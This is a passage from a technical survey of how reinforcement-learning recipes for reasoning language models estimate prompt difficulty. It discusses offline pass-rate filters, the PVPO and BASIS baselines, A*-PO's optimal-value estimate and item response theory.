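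Fixed scores also make some experiments easier to run. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) sorted training problems into easy, medium and hard by the base model's accuracy, then ran GRPO on each class with groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts. Larger groups lowered the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts when it trained on easy problems, and raised that share when it trained on hard ones. The difficulty label assigned before training therefore predicted how larger groups would affect the outcome of a whole run.

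### How developers filter prompts before training

Lambert reports that many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, but individual recipes vary more than this suggests. Four that describe their filters are *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi team's report on a reasoning model; *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025); *POLARIS* (An, Xie and colleagues); and *Rufus-Air* (2026), which has separate stages for reasoning and coding.

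| Recipe | Model that scored the prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Removed before training | Changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | A fine-tuned model | 10 | Most trivial prompts | Samples prompts with low success rates more often |
| He and colleagues | The model to be trained | 16 for maths, 8 for code | All correct or all incorrect | Drops fully solved prompts at each new stage |
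| An and colleagues | The model to be trained | 8 | All correct | Drops prompts above 0.9 after each phase |
| *Rufus-Air*, reasoning | The model to be trained | 16 during training | Pass rate of 0 or above 0.8 | Applies the same limits to every batch |
| *Rufus-Air*, coding | The "base policy" | 4 | All correct | None |

Developers use similar filters where answers aren't simply right or wrong. *OLMo 3 Think*, a set of notes on the open model Olmo 3, describes sampling eight responses to each chat prompt and comparing them with a reference answer. The filter keeps only prompts whose F1 score, a measure of overlap, is between 0.1 and 0.9.

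The scoring model isn't always the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts. The Kimi team used its filtered prompts to build data for a further round of fine-tuning, so the difficulty scores probably came from an earlier checkpoint. In *POLARIS V2*, An, Li and colleagues scored 106,000 problems with Qwen3-4B-2507 and kept 14,000. They also fine-tuned this model before reinforcement learning, which raised its result on the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition from 55.6 to 68.2. If the difficulty scores came from the model before fine-tuning, as the description suggests, they were already out of date when reinforcement learning began.

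These recipes also give up most of the precision that measuring in advance allows, because they draw only 4 to 16 rollouts per prompt, no more than an ordinary GRPO group. With 16 rollouts, the filter used by He and colleagues would permanently discard the invented prompt 19% of the time.

The coding stage of *Rufus-Air* avoids that mistake by keeping prompts with no correct answers in four rollouts. Four failures don't show that a prompt is hopeless, since a policy with a success probability of 0.10 fails all four 66% of the time. Training then uses groups of 64 rollouts, which would almost always include at least one success on such a prompt. The filter can still remove useful prompts, because it drops any that the policy solves in all four rollouts. This happens 6% of the time when the success probability is 0.5, about the most useful level.

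Reusing difficulty scores also has limits, because a different starting model needs new ones. He and colleagues scored the same maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. All of the smaller model's rollouts were correct on 32.4% of the problems, compared with 42.0% for the larger model, so the filter kept 46.2% of the problems for the smaller model and 37.3% for the larger. ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* describes a starker contrast, in which a dataset of 40,000 problems was skewed towards hard problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and towards easy ones for a 7-billion-parameter model.

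An and colleagues tested how much to remove from that dataset when training the 7-billion-parameter model. They got better results than with the full set when they dropped the problems the model solved in all eight rollouts, which left 26,000. Dropping every problem it solved more than half the time left 19,000 and hindered training. For a second model, Qwen3-4B, they filtered the first model's set again instead of returning to the original pool. Any problem removed as too easy for the first model was therefore missing, even if it would have been hard for Qwen3-4B.

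You can't tell from a pass rate whether a problem is sound. He et al. found incomplete questions among those that passed their difficulty filter, including one that asked only "Which number is greater than 0.7". The model had matched the listed answer at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps by guessing or because it had seen similar questions. The Kimi team removed problems whose answers a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. *Rufus-Air* requires an external model, gpt-oss-120b, to solve each problem at least once, as evidence that a solution exists. It uses a different model to check whether the problem is worth training on.

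### PVPO: the reference pass rate as a baseline

Reference pass rates can also serve as baselines. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PVPO*, do this with a method called Pre-estimated Value-based Policy Optimization. Before training, the reference policy answers each prompt M times, and its average reward becomes the prompt's static value estimate:

V_ref = ( r₁ + … + r_M ) / M.

They set M to 5 for questions that require several searches and to 16 for maths. The same rollouts serve as a filter. PVPO drops prompts that the reference policy always solves and keeps those it sometimes solves. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, attempts the prompts that the reference policy never solves. If it succeeds, its solution later replaces one of the trained model's own rollouts. (The paper's appendix instead describes removing all never-solved prompts, so it is unclear how many received this help.)

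During training, the current policy generates a group of rollouts for each prompt, as in GRPO, but the advantage is

A_i = r_i − V_ref.

Feng and colleagues call V_ref an anchor. For the invented prompt, it would stay at about 0.10 even after the current policy's success probability had risen to 0.40. A correct answer would then have an advantage of 0.90 and an incorrect one −0.10. The average advantage would be 0.40 × 0.90 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is how much the policy has improved on this prompt.

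Feng and colleagues argue that a baseline taken from the current policy can keep that policy from moving away from its existing behavior. This seems doubtful, because a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average update. If a fixed reference policy helps, the more plausible reasons are that it makes updates less noisy, that it provides a training signal when every response in a group gets the same reward, or that the method leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

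On four sets of search questions, the anchor raised average accuracy from GRPO's 56.8% to 58.3%, and adding the filter raised it to 61.0%. The filter contributed more than the anchor, though some of its gain may have come from the larger model's solutions.

PVPO also scored higher on average across five maths benchmarks, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the filter. With a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 41.3%, compared with 38.8% for GRPO, 39.9% for DAPO and 40.0% for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects for policy lag over whole answers. With a 14-billion-parameter model it scored 45.6%, about one point more than GSPO.

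Feng and colleagues also cut PVPO's group size from five rollouts to two on the search questions. It still reached 55.0%, close to GRPO's 56.8% with five, and by their measure used less than 40% of the computation. But they didn't report GRPO with two rollouts, so we can't tell how much the anchor helped.

Their measure also leaves out the rollouts from the reference policy. Scoring all 20,000 search questions five times takes 100,000 rollouts, while training for 1,000 steps, with eight questions per step and five rollouts per question, takes only 40,000. For a single short run, scoring the questions in advance can take more rollouts than the training it is meant to make more efficient. It makes sense only if later runs reuse the scores.

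### What a refresh concedes

PVPO's anchor isn't permanently fixed. Feng and colleagues update it every 500 steps in runs of 1,000 steps, so it is updated once, halfway through. Sampling the original checkpoint again would only give another noisy estimate of the same number, so a useful update has to use a newer checkpoint.

PVPO measures success probability at the start of a run and again at step 500. The second measurement implies that the current policy's success probability is the better target for a baseline, because otherwise the starting checkpoint's would still be right at step 500. The remaining disagreement is about how often to measure. SPO updates its estimate whenever a prompt comes up, while PVPO measures only twice per run.

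The same concession is implicit in filtering recipes that remove solved prompts between stages. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a recipe for models that fix software bugs, starts with 1,200 problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Every 100 steps, it adds 500 problems that the current model fails in all 16. The starting checkpoint's scores couldn't reliably identify which problems the model would fail at that point.

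Infrequent updates keep some of the benefits of a fixed score. Between updates, the baseline doesn't depend on the rollouts compared with it, and it comes from a known checkpoint. PVPO's results also suggest that a score can stay useful for some time. On maths, PVPO used only scores from before training for its first 500 steps, and by then it had matched the accuracy that GRPO reached after 1,000. Its filter may account for much of that speed, though.

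### BASIS: old scores corrected by new results

A trainer can use a few new results to correct all the old scores together, instead of measuring every prompt again. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *BASIS* with one new rollout per prompt.

Before training, the reference policy answers each prompt 64 times (32 in experiments with a second model), and the system stores the pass rate q. At each training step, BASIS adjusts all the stored pass rates with a single number β:

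v = q·e^(1/β) / ( 1 − q + q·e^(1/β) ).

The adjusted pass rate is the optimal policy's success probability under a KL penalty of strength β. An earlier method, A*-PO, also uses this idea. The adjustment multiplies each prompt's odds of success, p/(1−p), by e^(1/β). A large β leaves the pass rates almost unchanged, and a small one moves them towards 1. With β = 0.74, the invented prompt's pass rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Gong and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so β here is only a setting that lets the predictions rise as the model improves.

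BASIS then compares its predictions with the new results. For binary rewards, the baseline for prompt i simplifies to

b_i = v_i · [ Σ r_j/(1−v_j) ] / [ Σ v_j/(1−v_j) ],

where both sums run over the other prompts in the batch. If those prompts do about as well as predicted, the ratio is close to 1. If they do better, the ratio rises and so does the baseline.

Suppose the batch holds three other prompts with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model solves the last two. The numerator is 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 and the denominator is 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25, so the ratio is 1.33. The invented prompt's baseline rises from 0.30 to 0.40, even though the ratio doesn't use that prompt's new rollout. A real batch has 512 prompts, which makes the correction much less noisy.

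BASIS chooses β at each step by trying 230 values and taking the one whose baselines best match the batch's rewards. In training runs with Qwen3-4B, β began near its upper limit of 5 and settled at about 0.4 by step 80. For a prompt with a stored pass rate of 0.10, the prediction thus rose from about 0.12 to about 0.58. Because β is chosen using the same rewards that the baselines are then compared with, the baselines are no longer strictly independent of those rewards. Gong and colleagues note that choosing β from the previous batch would avoid this.

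They first tested the baselines on a checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from partway through training, using 256 rollouts per prompt to approximate the true success probabilities. BASIS had 69% less squared error than REINFORCE++, which uses the batch's average reward as the baseline for every prompt. It was also more accurate than a GRPO group mean from eight rollouts, though BASIS also used stored rollouts.

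They then trained Qwen3-4B with the algorithms GRPO, GSPO and GPG (a simplified relative of GRPO). Each entry below gives the average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and the training time.

| Algorithm | Eight rollouts per prompt, 300 steps | One rollout with REINFORCE++, 300 steps | One rollout with BASIS, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1%, 15.5 hours | 43.1%, 17.7 hours | 47.3%, 8.3 hours |
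| GPG | 49.2%, 14.0 hours | 46.3%, 12.9 hours | 48.3%, 6.4 hours |
| GSPO | 50.2%, 14.4 hours | 49.5%, 13.0 hours | 48.1%, 7.2 hours |

BASIS roughly matched the eight-rollout version of GRPO and came within about two points of the other two, with half as many training steps. BASIS saved time by stopping early. Every method generated 512 rollouts per step, and 300 steps with BASIS took about as long as 300 steps with eight rollouts per prompt.

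Computing the stored pass rates also took time. The reference policy generated 64 answers to each of 17,398 prompts, or about 1.1 million answers, more than 14 times the 76,800 used in a BASIS training run. Gong and colleagues report that this took a few hours on the same machine, since generation alone is faster than training. For a single run, those hours offset much of the roughly seven hours that BASIS saves. The researchers reused the pass rates across many experiments, so the added time was less than 5% of training time for each.

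### Whether the ranking survives training

The main objection to a fixed score is that it becomes outdated as the model trains. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises offline filters on this ground, calling difficulty "a moving target". An and colleagues found that, for both models they trained, hard problems dominated the filtered training sets at the start and easy ones dominated by the end. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), filtering with fixed scores brought only small gains, while filtering during training did better.

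Defenders of a fixed reference policy can reply that prompts may keep their order of difficulty even when their success probabilities change. If training makes every problem easier, the hardest problems at the start may still be the hardest at the end. A stable order would be enough for a curriculum that goes from easy problems to hard ones.

A filter with fixed limits needs prompts' current success probabilities, not just their order. Suppose training multiplies every prompt's odds of success by 12, roughly the factor that BASIS settled on. Success probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 become 0.39, 0.57 and 0.92. The order is the same, but a filter that keeps prompts between 0.2 and 0.8 should now drop the one prompt it kept and keep the two it dropped. A baseline also needs more than the order, since it has to predict the reward itself.

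BASIS takes the difficulty ranking of prompts from the reference policy and the overall difficulty level from the current policy. Its formula for v can't change the ranking, and the correction from the batch is nearly the same for every prompt, so BASIS would predict badly if training had substantially reordered the prompts.

The accuracy of BASIS gives a rough measure of how much of the prompt ranking stayed the same. REINFORCE++ gives every prompt in a batch the same baseline, so its squared error is close to the variance of the true success probabilities across prompts. BASIS reduced this error by 69%. The adjusted reference scores must therefore have explained about two-thirds of the variance, which implies a correlation of at least roughly 0.8 with the later model's success probabilities. This is a linear correlation, not a rank correlation, and it comes from a single checkpoint of one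 model. Still, a correlation this high would be unlikely if the order had largely changed.

Gong and colleagues also found that increasing the stored rollouts from 8 to 64 per prompt cut the error by 55–59% at early, middle and late checkpoints. This suggests that the old scores are still related to the current model's performance late in training, since making them more precise would otherwise help little. This test is harder to interpret, though, because some of the gain could come from how BASIS sets its baseline, which is zero for any prompt with a stored pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. With eight rollouts, a prompt that the reference policy solves 90% of the time gets a perfect score 43% of the time, and zero is then a very poor prediction. With 64 rollouts this almost never happens.

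There is also evidence against frozen scores, since the MoPPS variant that never updated them did worse as training went on. This doesn't necessarily contradict the BASIS result, because BASIS corrects the overall level at every step, whereas the frozen MoPPS variant kept selecting prompts near 0.5 on the original scale. A general rise in success probabilities would have been enough to make those prompts too easy, although the order of prompts by difficulty may have changed as well.

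## The case for the optimal policy

Reference scores go out of date because training moves the model away from the reference policy. The optimal policy doesn't change during a run if the reward, the reference policy and the strength β of the KL penalty stay fixed, because these three determine it completely. If the goal of training is to reach the optimal policy, a developer could define a prompt's difficulty by how well that policy does on it, and would not have to measure difficulty again during the run.

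*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method, A*-PO, on this idea. The method uses the optimal value V*(x), the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can reach on prompt x. Although V* describes the optimal policy, the reference policy's answers are enough to compute it.

### The optimal value of a prompt

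Rearranging DPO's equation for the reward (with natural logarithms throughout) gives

r(x,y) − β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = β log Z(x).

The left side is an answer's reward minus its share of the KL penalty. The right side doesn't depend on the answer, so every answer has the same net score under the optimal policy, and that score is the optimal value:

V*(x) = β log Z(x).

Z(x), the term that cancels in DPO, is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. With a binary reward, exp(r/β) has only two possible values. It is e^(1/β) for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one, so

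V*(x) = β log( 1 − p + p·e^(1/β) ),

where p is the reference policy's success probability.

V* is not itself a success probability. On the invented geometry prompt, with p = 0.10 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy succeeds with probability 0.45. Its KL penalty comes to 0.20, which leaves V* = 0.25. (BASIS uses the 0.45 as its prediction, and A*-PO uses the 0.25.)

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves two identities that help interpret V*. The score of any policy π, after the penalty, is V* − β·KL(π ‖ π*), so V* is the maximum score, and only the optimal policy reaches it. V* also equals p + β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*), where p is the reference policy's success probability, so V* is never below p.

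How far V* lies above p depends on β. A large β heavily penalizes any movement away from the reference policy, so V* stays close to p. When β is small, the term p·e^(1/β) dominates and V* is approximately 1 + β log p, which tends to 1 as β approaches zero for every prompt with p above zero. If p is zero, V* is zero for any β.

| β | V* at p = 0.01 | V* at p = 0.1 | V* at p = 0.5 | V* at p = 0.9 |
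|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 1/8 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.9954 | 0.9977 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 |

At β = 0.001, a prompt the reference policy solves one time in ten and one it solves nine times in ten differ in V* by about 0.002. Even a prompt with a success probability of one in a million has a V* of 0.986. These values are correct, since with a penalty this weak the optimal policy solves nearly every prompt that the reference policy can solve at all. But they are a poor measure of difficulty because they do little more than separate solvable prompts from unsolvable ones.

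### How A*-PO works

In stage one, before training, the reference policy answers each prompt N times. The estimated value is

V̂*(x) = β log( (1/N) Σ exp(r_i/β) ),

which for binary rewards is the formula for V* with the pass rate in place of p. Brantley and colleagues use N = 8. This stage needs no gradients, so fast generation software can do all of it in parallel.

In stage two, the current policy generates one rollout per prompt, and the trainer lowers the squared error

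ℓ = ( β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − ( r(x,y) − V̂*(x) ) )².

The term r − V̂* estimates the optimal advantage, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the optimal value. The loss trains the model to make each answer more or less likely than it is under the reference policy, in proportion to that advantage. If V̂* is exact, the optimal policy has zero error on every answer, no matter which policy generated the answer.

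On the invented prompt with β = 0.5, the exact value is 0.247. A correct answer has an optimal advantage of 0.753, and dividing by β gives a target log-ratio of 1.506, so the answer should become 4.5 times as likely. An incorrect answer has a target log-ratio of −0.494 and should become 0.61 times as likely. The probability of success then rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and that of failure falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The new probabilities sum to one, and 0.247 is the only value for which they do.

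A*-PO needs neither a group of rollouts nor a second network to predict rewards. It also drops PPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can change the policy, and relies instead on the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

### Errors in the estimated value

The estimate V̂* is too low on average. The logarithm rises more slowly as its argument grows, so overestimating p raises V̂* by less than underestimating p lowers it. For the invented prompt with eight samples and β = 0.5, the average estimate is about 0.21, while the true value is 0.25. At β = 0.001, the estimate is 0 if all eight samples fail, which happens 43% of the time, and about 0.998 otherwise. The average estimate is then about 0.57, while the true value is 0.998.

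In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also find that estimates of log Z(x) from a few rollouts can be highly unstable when the penalty is weak.

Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO nevertheless approaches the optimal policy's expected reward under three assumptions. The reference policy must solve every prompt with probability at least v_ref > 0, the model must be able to represent the optimal policy, and the log-ratios in the loss must be bounded. The gap in reward then shrinks as training continues and as N grows. The part that depends on N falls only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

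Because of the lower bound v_ref, the method doesn't need deliberate exploration, meaning any mechanism for finding answers the model rarely gives. If every prompt has a success probability of at least 0.05, then 50 samples will include a correct answer more than 90% of the time. Brantley and colleagues consider this condition realistic because they don't expect reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems it fails in all of 50 attempts. POPE is based on the opposite expectation and trains on problems that the base model failed 128 times.

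One step of the proof needs more samples than the theorem asks for. It bounds the error in V̂* by

β · min( e^(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref ) · |pass rate − p|.

The factor 1/v_ref is valid only if the pass rate among the samples doesn't fall far below v_ref. If p = v_ref = 0.1, β = 0.001 and every sample fails, the formula bounds the error at 0.001, but the actual error is 0.998. For the step to hold, N, the number of samples per prompt, must at least be large enough that every solvable prompt gets a correct sample. With 7,500 prompts at p = 0.1, a 95% chance of this requires about 113 samples per prompt, while A*-PO draws eight.

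### Two values of β

The theory uses a single β for both the value and the penalty, but the implementation uses β₁ = 1/2 to compute V̂* in stage one and β₂ = 0.001 to train the model in stage two. Gao (2025), one of the method's developers, explains in a post about the work that the larger β₁ gives a smoother estimate of V*, while the smaller β₂ loosens the penalty so that the model can optimize the reward.

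The stored value is therefore the optimal value of an objective with a penalty 500 times as strong as the one in training. For the invented prompt, the stored value is about 0.25, whereas the optimal value of the training objective is 0.998.

With this mismatch, no policy can bring the loss to zero. A correct answer now has a target log-ratio of (1 − 0.247)/0.001 = 753, so zero loss would require making it e^753 times as likely. Since correct answers have a total probability of 0.10, they can become at most ten times as likely. With the matching value of 0.9977, the target would have been that tenfold increase.

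The general theorem doesn't cover this setting either. It assumes that the error in V̂* disappears as N grows, but here an error of about 0.75 would remain however many samples the reference policy generated. Even with matching values, the guarantee is weaker at β₂ because the terms that shrink with training time are proportional to 1/√β, other things being equal. Lowering β from 1/2 to 0.001 makes them about 22 times as large.

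Training works in spite of this because the value enters the update only as a baseline. The direction that lowers the loss is

2β · ( r − V̂* − β log( π_θ / π_ref ) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x).

This is the policy gradient for reward minus KL penalty, with V̂* subtracted. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves the equivalence for a loss of the same form, provided the current policy generates the answers. Under that condition, subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged, and the target is the optimal policy for β₂, whatever the value of β₁.

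Brantley and colleagues rely on the same cancellation in a separate theorem about log-linear policies, a simple class in which fixed features of an answer determine its probability. The error in V̂* cancels out of the average gradient, and the guarantee contains neither N nor v_ref. For that class, convergence doesn't require the baseline to be the optimal value.

As implemented, A*-PO's baseline is the reference policy's pass rate raised by a fixed curve, with the largest increases in the middle of the range, so it isn't accurate to describe it as the value of the policy that training aims at. Ranking prompts by V̂* gives the same order as ranking them by reference pass rate. The curve only adds a guess at how much training will improve the pass rate on each prompt.

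The mismatch could matter more when the answers come from an older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) studies updates that use such answers with a KL penalty but don't reweight whole answers to correct for their age. It proves that the optimal policy is a resting point of these updates only if the baseline there equals the optimal value for the same β. A*-PO splits each batch of 256 rollouts into two updates, so its answers are at most one update old and the effect should be slight.

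Even with older answers, using the wrong value may do limited harm. Xu and colleagues analyze this kind of loss with the average reward in place of the optimal value, as in the training of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The exact solution then optimizes a different objective, which adds a penalty on large changes in probability, and it changes probabilities less on prompts with low success rates. But when β is small, it still moves nearly all the probability to correct answers. At p = 0.1 and β = 0.001, it makes each incorrect answer about e^100 times less likely. Xu and colleagues argue that the smaller changes make training more robust to errors from small samples.

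### What the experiments found

Brantley and colleagues trained three sizes of the base model Qwen2.5 on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. GRPO generated two rollouts per prompt. The times for A*-PO include stage one. Memory is the peak share of available GPU memory used, and MATH500 is a set of 500 test problems.

| Model and method | Hours | Memory | KL from the reference policy | MATH500 |
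|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 15.0 | 42.2% | 0.091 | 58.0% |
| 1.5B, A*-PO | 6.9 | 41.6% | 0.069 | 57.8% |
| 3B, GRPO | 18.3 | 49.8% | 0.102 | 66.0% |
| 3B, A*-PO | 8.8 | 49.3% | 0.082 | 66.2% |
| 7B, GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| 7B, A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

A*-PO took about half as long as GRPO at every size because it generated half as many rollouts and made half as many updates. It used almost as much memory as GRPO. It saved more memory compared with PPO, which has a second network, and REBEL, a regression method that processes two answers at once. At 7B, REBEL used 98.8% of the memory and took 14.7 hours to reach 74.6%.

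The accuracy results are less decisive. With 500 problems and one answer to each, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a three-point lead could be chance. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because it used groups of two answers, which are both right or both wrong half the time at a success probability of 0.5 and 82% of the time at 0.1. A*-PO's smaller KL divergence may partly reflect its penalty coefficient, which was ten times GRPO's.

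A test with longer answers gave similar results. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,000 problems, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. On average across four competition sets, 21.6% of A*-PO's answers were correct, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO and about 90 with either of the others. PPO solved 55.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO.

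In further experiments with the 3B model, Brantley and colleagues varied the number of stage-one samples, N, from 1 to 32. The training reward rose almost steadily with N, while accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at N = 8. They link this plateau to how much the model improves during training. Across their models and datasets, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was between the reference policy's rates of succeeding at least once in four attempts and at least once in eight. That is a sizeable improvement, but well short of the optimal policy at β₂, which would solve nearly everything the reference policy ever solves.

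They also tried removing every prompt that the reference policy failed in all N samples. With N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy of the runs they compared, slightly above the run without a filter. The filter drops some solvable prompts by chance, but the result suggests that losing them did little harm on this dataset.

The most informative experiment for the choice of policy varied β₁ from infinity, which gives the plain reference pass rate, down to 1/8. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy improved as β₁ fell. Raising the reference policy's pass rates therefore helped, which counts in favour of A*-PO's baseline over the unadjusted one that Feng and colleagues use in PVPO.

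The optimal value isn't necessarily the right baseline. If it were, the best β₁ should equal β₂, the value in the objective, which is 0.001. Brantley and colleagues expect the opposite, and warn that a smaller β₁ may give "an overly optimistic estimate" that the model can't realistically achieve. Their warning is a reason to want a baseline that forecasts what the trained model will do, and the optimal policy at β₂ is a bad forecast. The β that BASIS fits during training also settled far from zero, at about 0.4.

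### Whether a fixed optimal value goes stale

Xu and Ding object that A*-PO depends on an estimate that stays fixed as the policy changes, and that its KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference.

The objection about the penalty is weak at β₂ = 0.001. Increasing the success probability on the invented prompt from 0.10 to nearly 1 raises the reward by about 0.9. It requires a KL divergence of about 2.3, so the penalty is only 0.0023.

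Brantley and colleagues had already answered the complaint about a fixed estimate when they introduced A*-PO. PPO and GRPO repeatedly improve on the current policy, so they need an estimate of how well that policy does. A*-PO "directly aims to learn π*", and the value of π* doesn't change when the current policy does. By this reasoning, a baseline that followed the current policy would estimate the wrong value.

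The answer is sound for the algorithm in the theory, which uses one β. It is much weaker for the algorithm in the experiments, where the stored value is neither the current policy's nor the target's. Suppose the current policy's success probability on the invented prompt has risen to 0.40. The stored 0.25 is then too low as a prediction of the next reward and far below the objective's optimal value of 0.998. The baseline still leaves the average update unchanged, but this does not set it apart, because the same is true of PVPO's static baseline and SPO's moving one.

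A later method from some of the same researchers allows each prompt's value to change during training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAPL, which uses A*-PO's loss but replaces the fixed reference policy with a recent copy of the model. The copy generates eight rollouts per prompt and supplies the success probability in V*. In the maths experiments, the trainer replaced the copy every 50 updates. Each replacement changes the reference policy in the KL penalty, so it defines a new optimal policy and a new value for every prompt.

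OAPL scored higher than GRPO on three sets of competition problems. On programming tasks, it matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a model trained with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 rollouts, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of refreshing the value, because OAPL also differs from GRPO in its loss and in how it uses old rollouts.

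Ritter and colleagues use two values of β, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001, and explain that this gives more freedom in choosing settings. Some of their programming rollouts were about 400 updates old, and Cao and colleagues require the baseline to equal the optimal value for old rollouts like these. With β₁ = 1, a prompt that the copy solves 10% of the time gets a value of 0.16 instead of the required 0.998, but training remained stable.

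## The case for a population of models

When a prompt's difficulty is measured by the success rate of a single model, whether the current, reference or optimal policy, the difficulty changes with the model. Schools have long had a similar problem, because a question that most of a strong class answers correctly may still be hard. Examiners therefore use item response theory (IRT) to estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. Researchers apply IRT to language models by treating each model as a student, or respondent, and each prompt as a test question, or item.

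### One difficulty, many success probabilities

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. An item's difficulty b is the same for every model, but its success probability depends on the model's ability. An item with b = 1 has a success probability of 0.27 for a model of ability 0 and 0.73 for a model of ability 2.

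The invented geometry problem fits this description. If its difficulty is 1, its three success probabilities imply abilities of about −1.2 for the reference policy, 0.6 for the current policy and 2.7 for the external model. Those abilities predict how the three models would do on other problems.

| Model | Ability θ | Easier problem, b = 0 | Geometry problem, b = 1 | Harder problem, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
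| Reference policy | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Current policy | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| External model | 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Every language model succeeds less often on each successive problem of the three. The Rasch model assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for all language models, since raising a model's ability by d multiplies its odds of success on every prompt by e^d and so can't change the order.

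BASIS already relies on this assumption. Its adjusted pass rates are the Rasch predictions for a model whose ability has risen by 1/β, so a β of about 0.4 is equivalent to estimating that training raised the model's ability by about 2.5.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that for one fixed model, the Rasch probability is just that model's success probability written in another way. A single model's results determine only θ − b, the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty, so a capable model on hard items looks the same as a weak model on easy ones. We need answers from several models to separate difficulty from ability.

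The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(correct) = σ( a(θ − b) ).

The parameter *a* sets how sharply the probability of success rises as a model's ability passes the item's difficulty, *b* (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). For an item with *b* = 1, models of ability 0 and 2 succeed with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88 if *a* = 2, but 0.38 and 0.62 if *a* = 0.5.

With unequal discriminations, the order of difficulty can again depend on the model. Suppose one item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, and another has b = 1.5 and a = 0.5. A model of ability 0 solves the first with probability 0.12 and the second with probability 0.32, while a model of ability 2 solves them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.56. The item with the higher b is therefore easier for the weaker model. Only the Rasch model fully supports a single difficulty ranking of prompts that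 holds for every model.

### Fitting the parameters from a table

The data for IRT are a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Fitting means choosing the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. For the Rasch model, the quantity to maximise is

log L = Σ [ y·log σ(θ − b) + (1 − y)·log( 1 − σ(θ − b) ) ],

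where y is the entry in a cell, θ and b belong to that cell's model and item, and the sum covers all filled cells.

With abilities fixed, the best-fitting difficulty for an item is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. Suppose four models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2. If two of them solve an item, its difficulty is 0.5, and if three solve it, about −0.9. If all four solve it, no finite difficulty fits, because a lower difficulty always makes the result more probable. A pass rate of exactly 1 poses the same problem, and a prior distribution on difficulty solves it. The same rule gives each model's ability when the difficulties are fixed.

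A simple procedure alternates between the two steps until the estimates stop changing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits the two-parameter model this way. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives. The classical method averages over the unknown abilities and estimates only the difficulties, but it suits tests of about a hundred items at most. For larger datasets, the paper uses variational inference, which approximates the uncertainty about each ability and difficulty with a normal distribution. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also uses variational inference to fit a Rasch model to benchmarks for coding agents.

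The table doesn't need to be complete. Suppose only models of ability 2 have tried one problem, only models of ability 0 have tried another, and both groups succeeded 60% of the time. The pass rates are equal, but the difficulties are 1.6 and −0.4. These difficulties can be estimated only if other problems connect the two groups, since otherwise there is no way to tell from the table which group is stronger.

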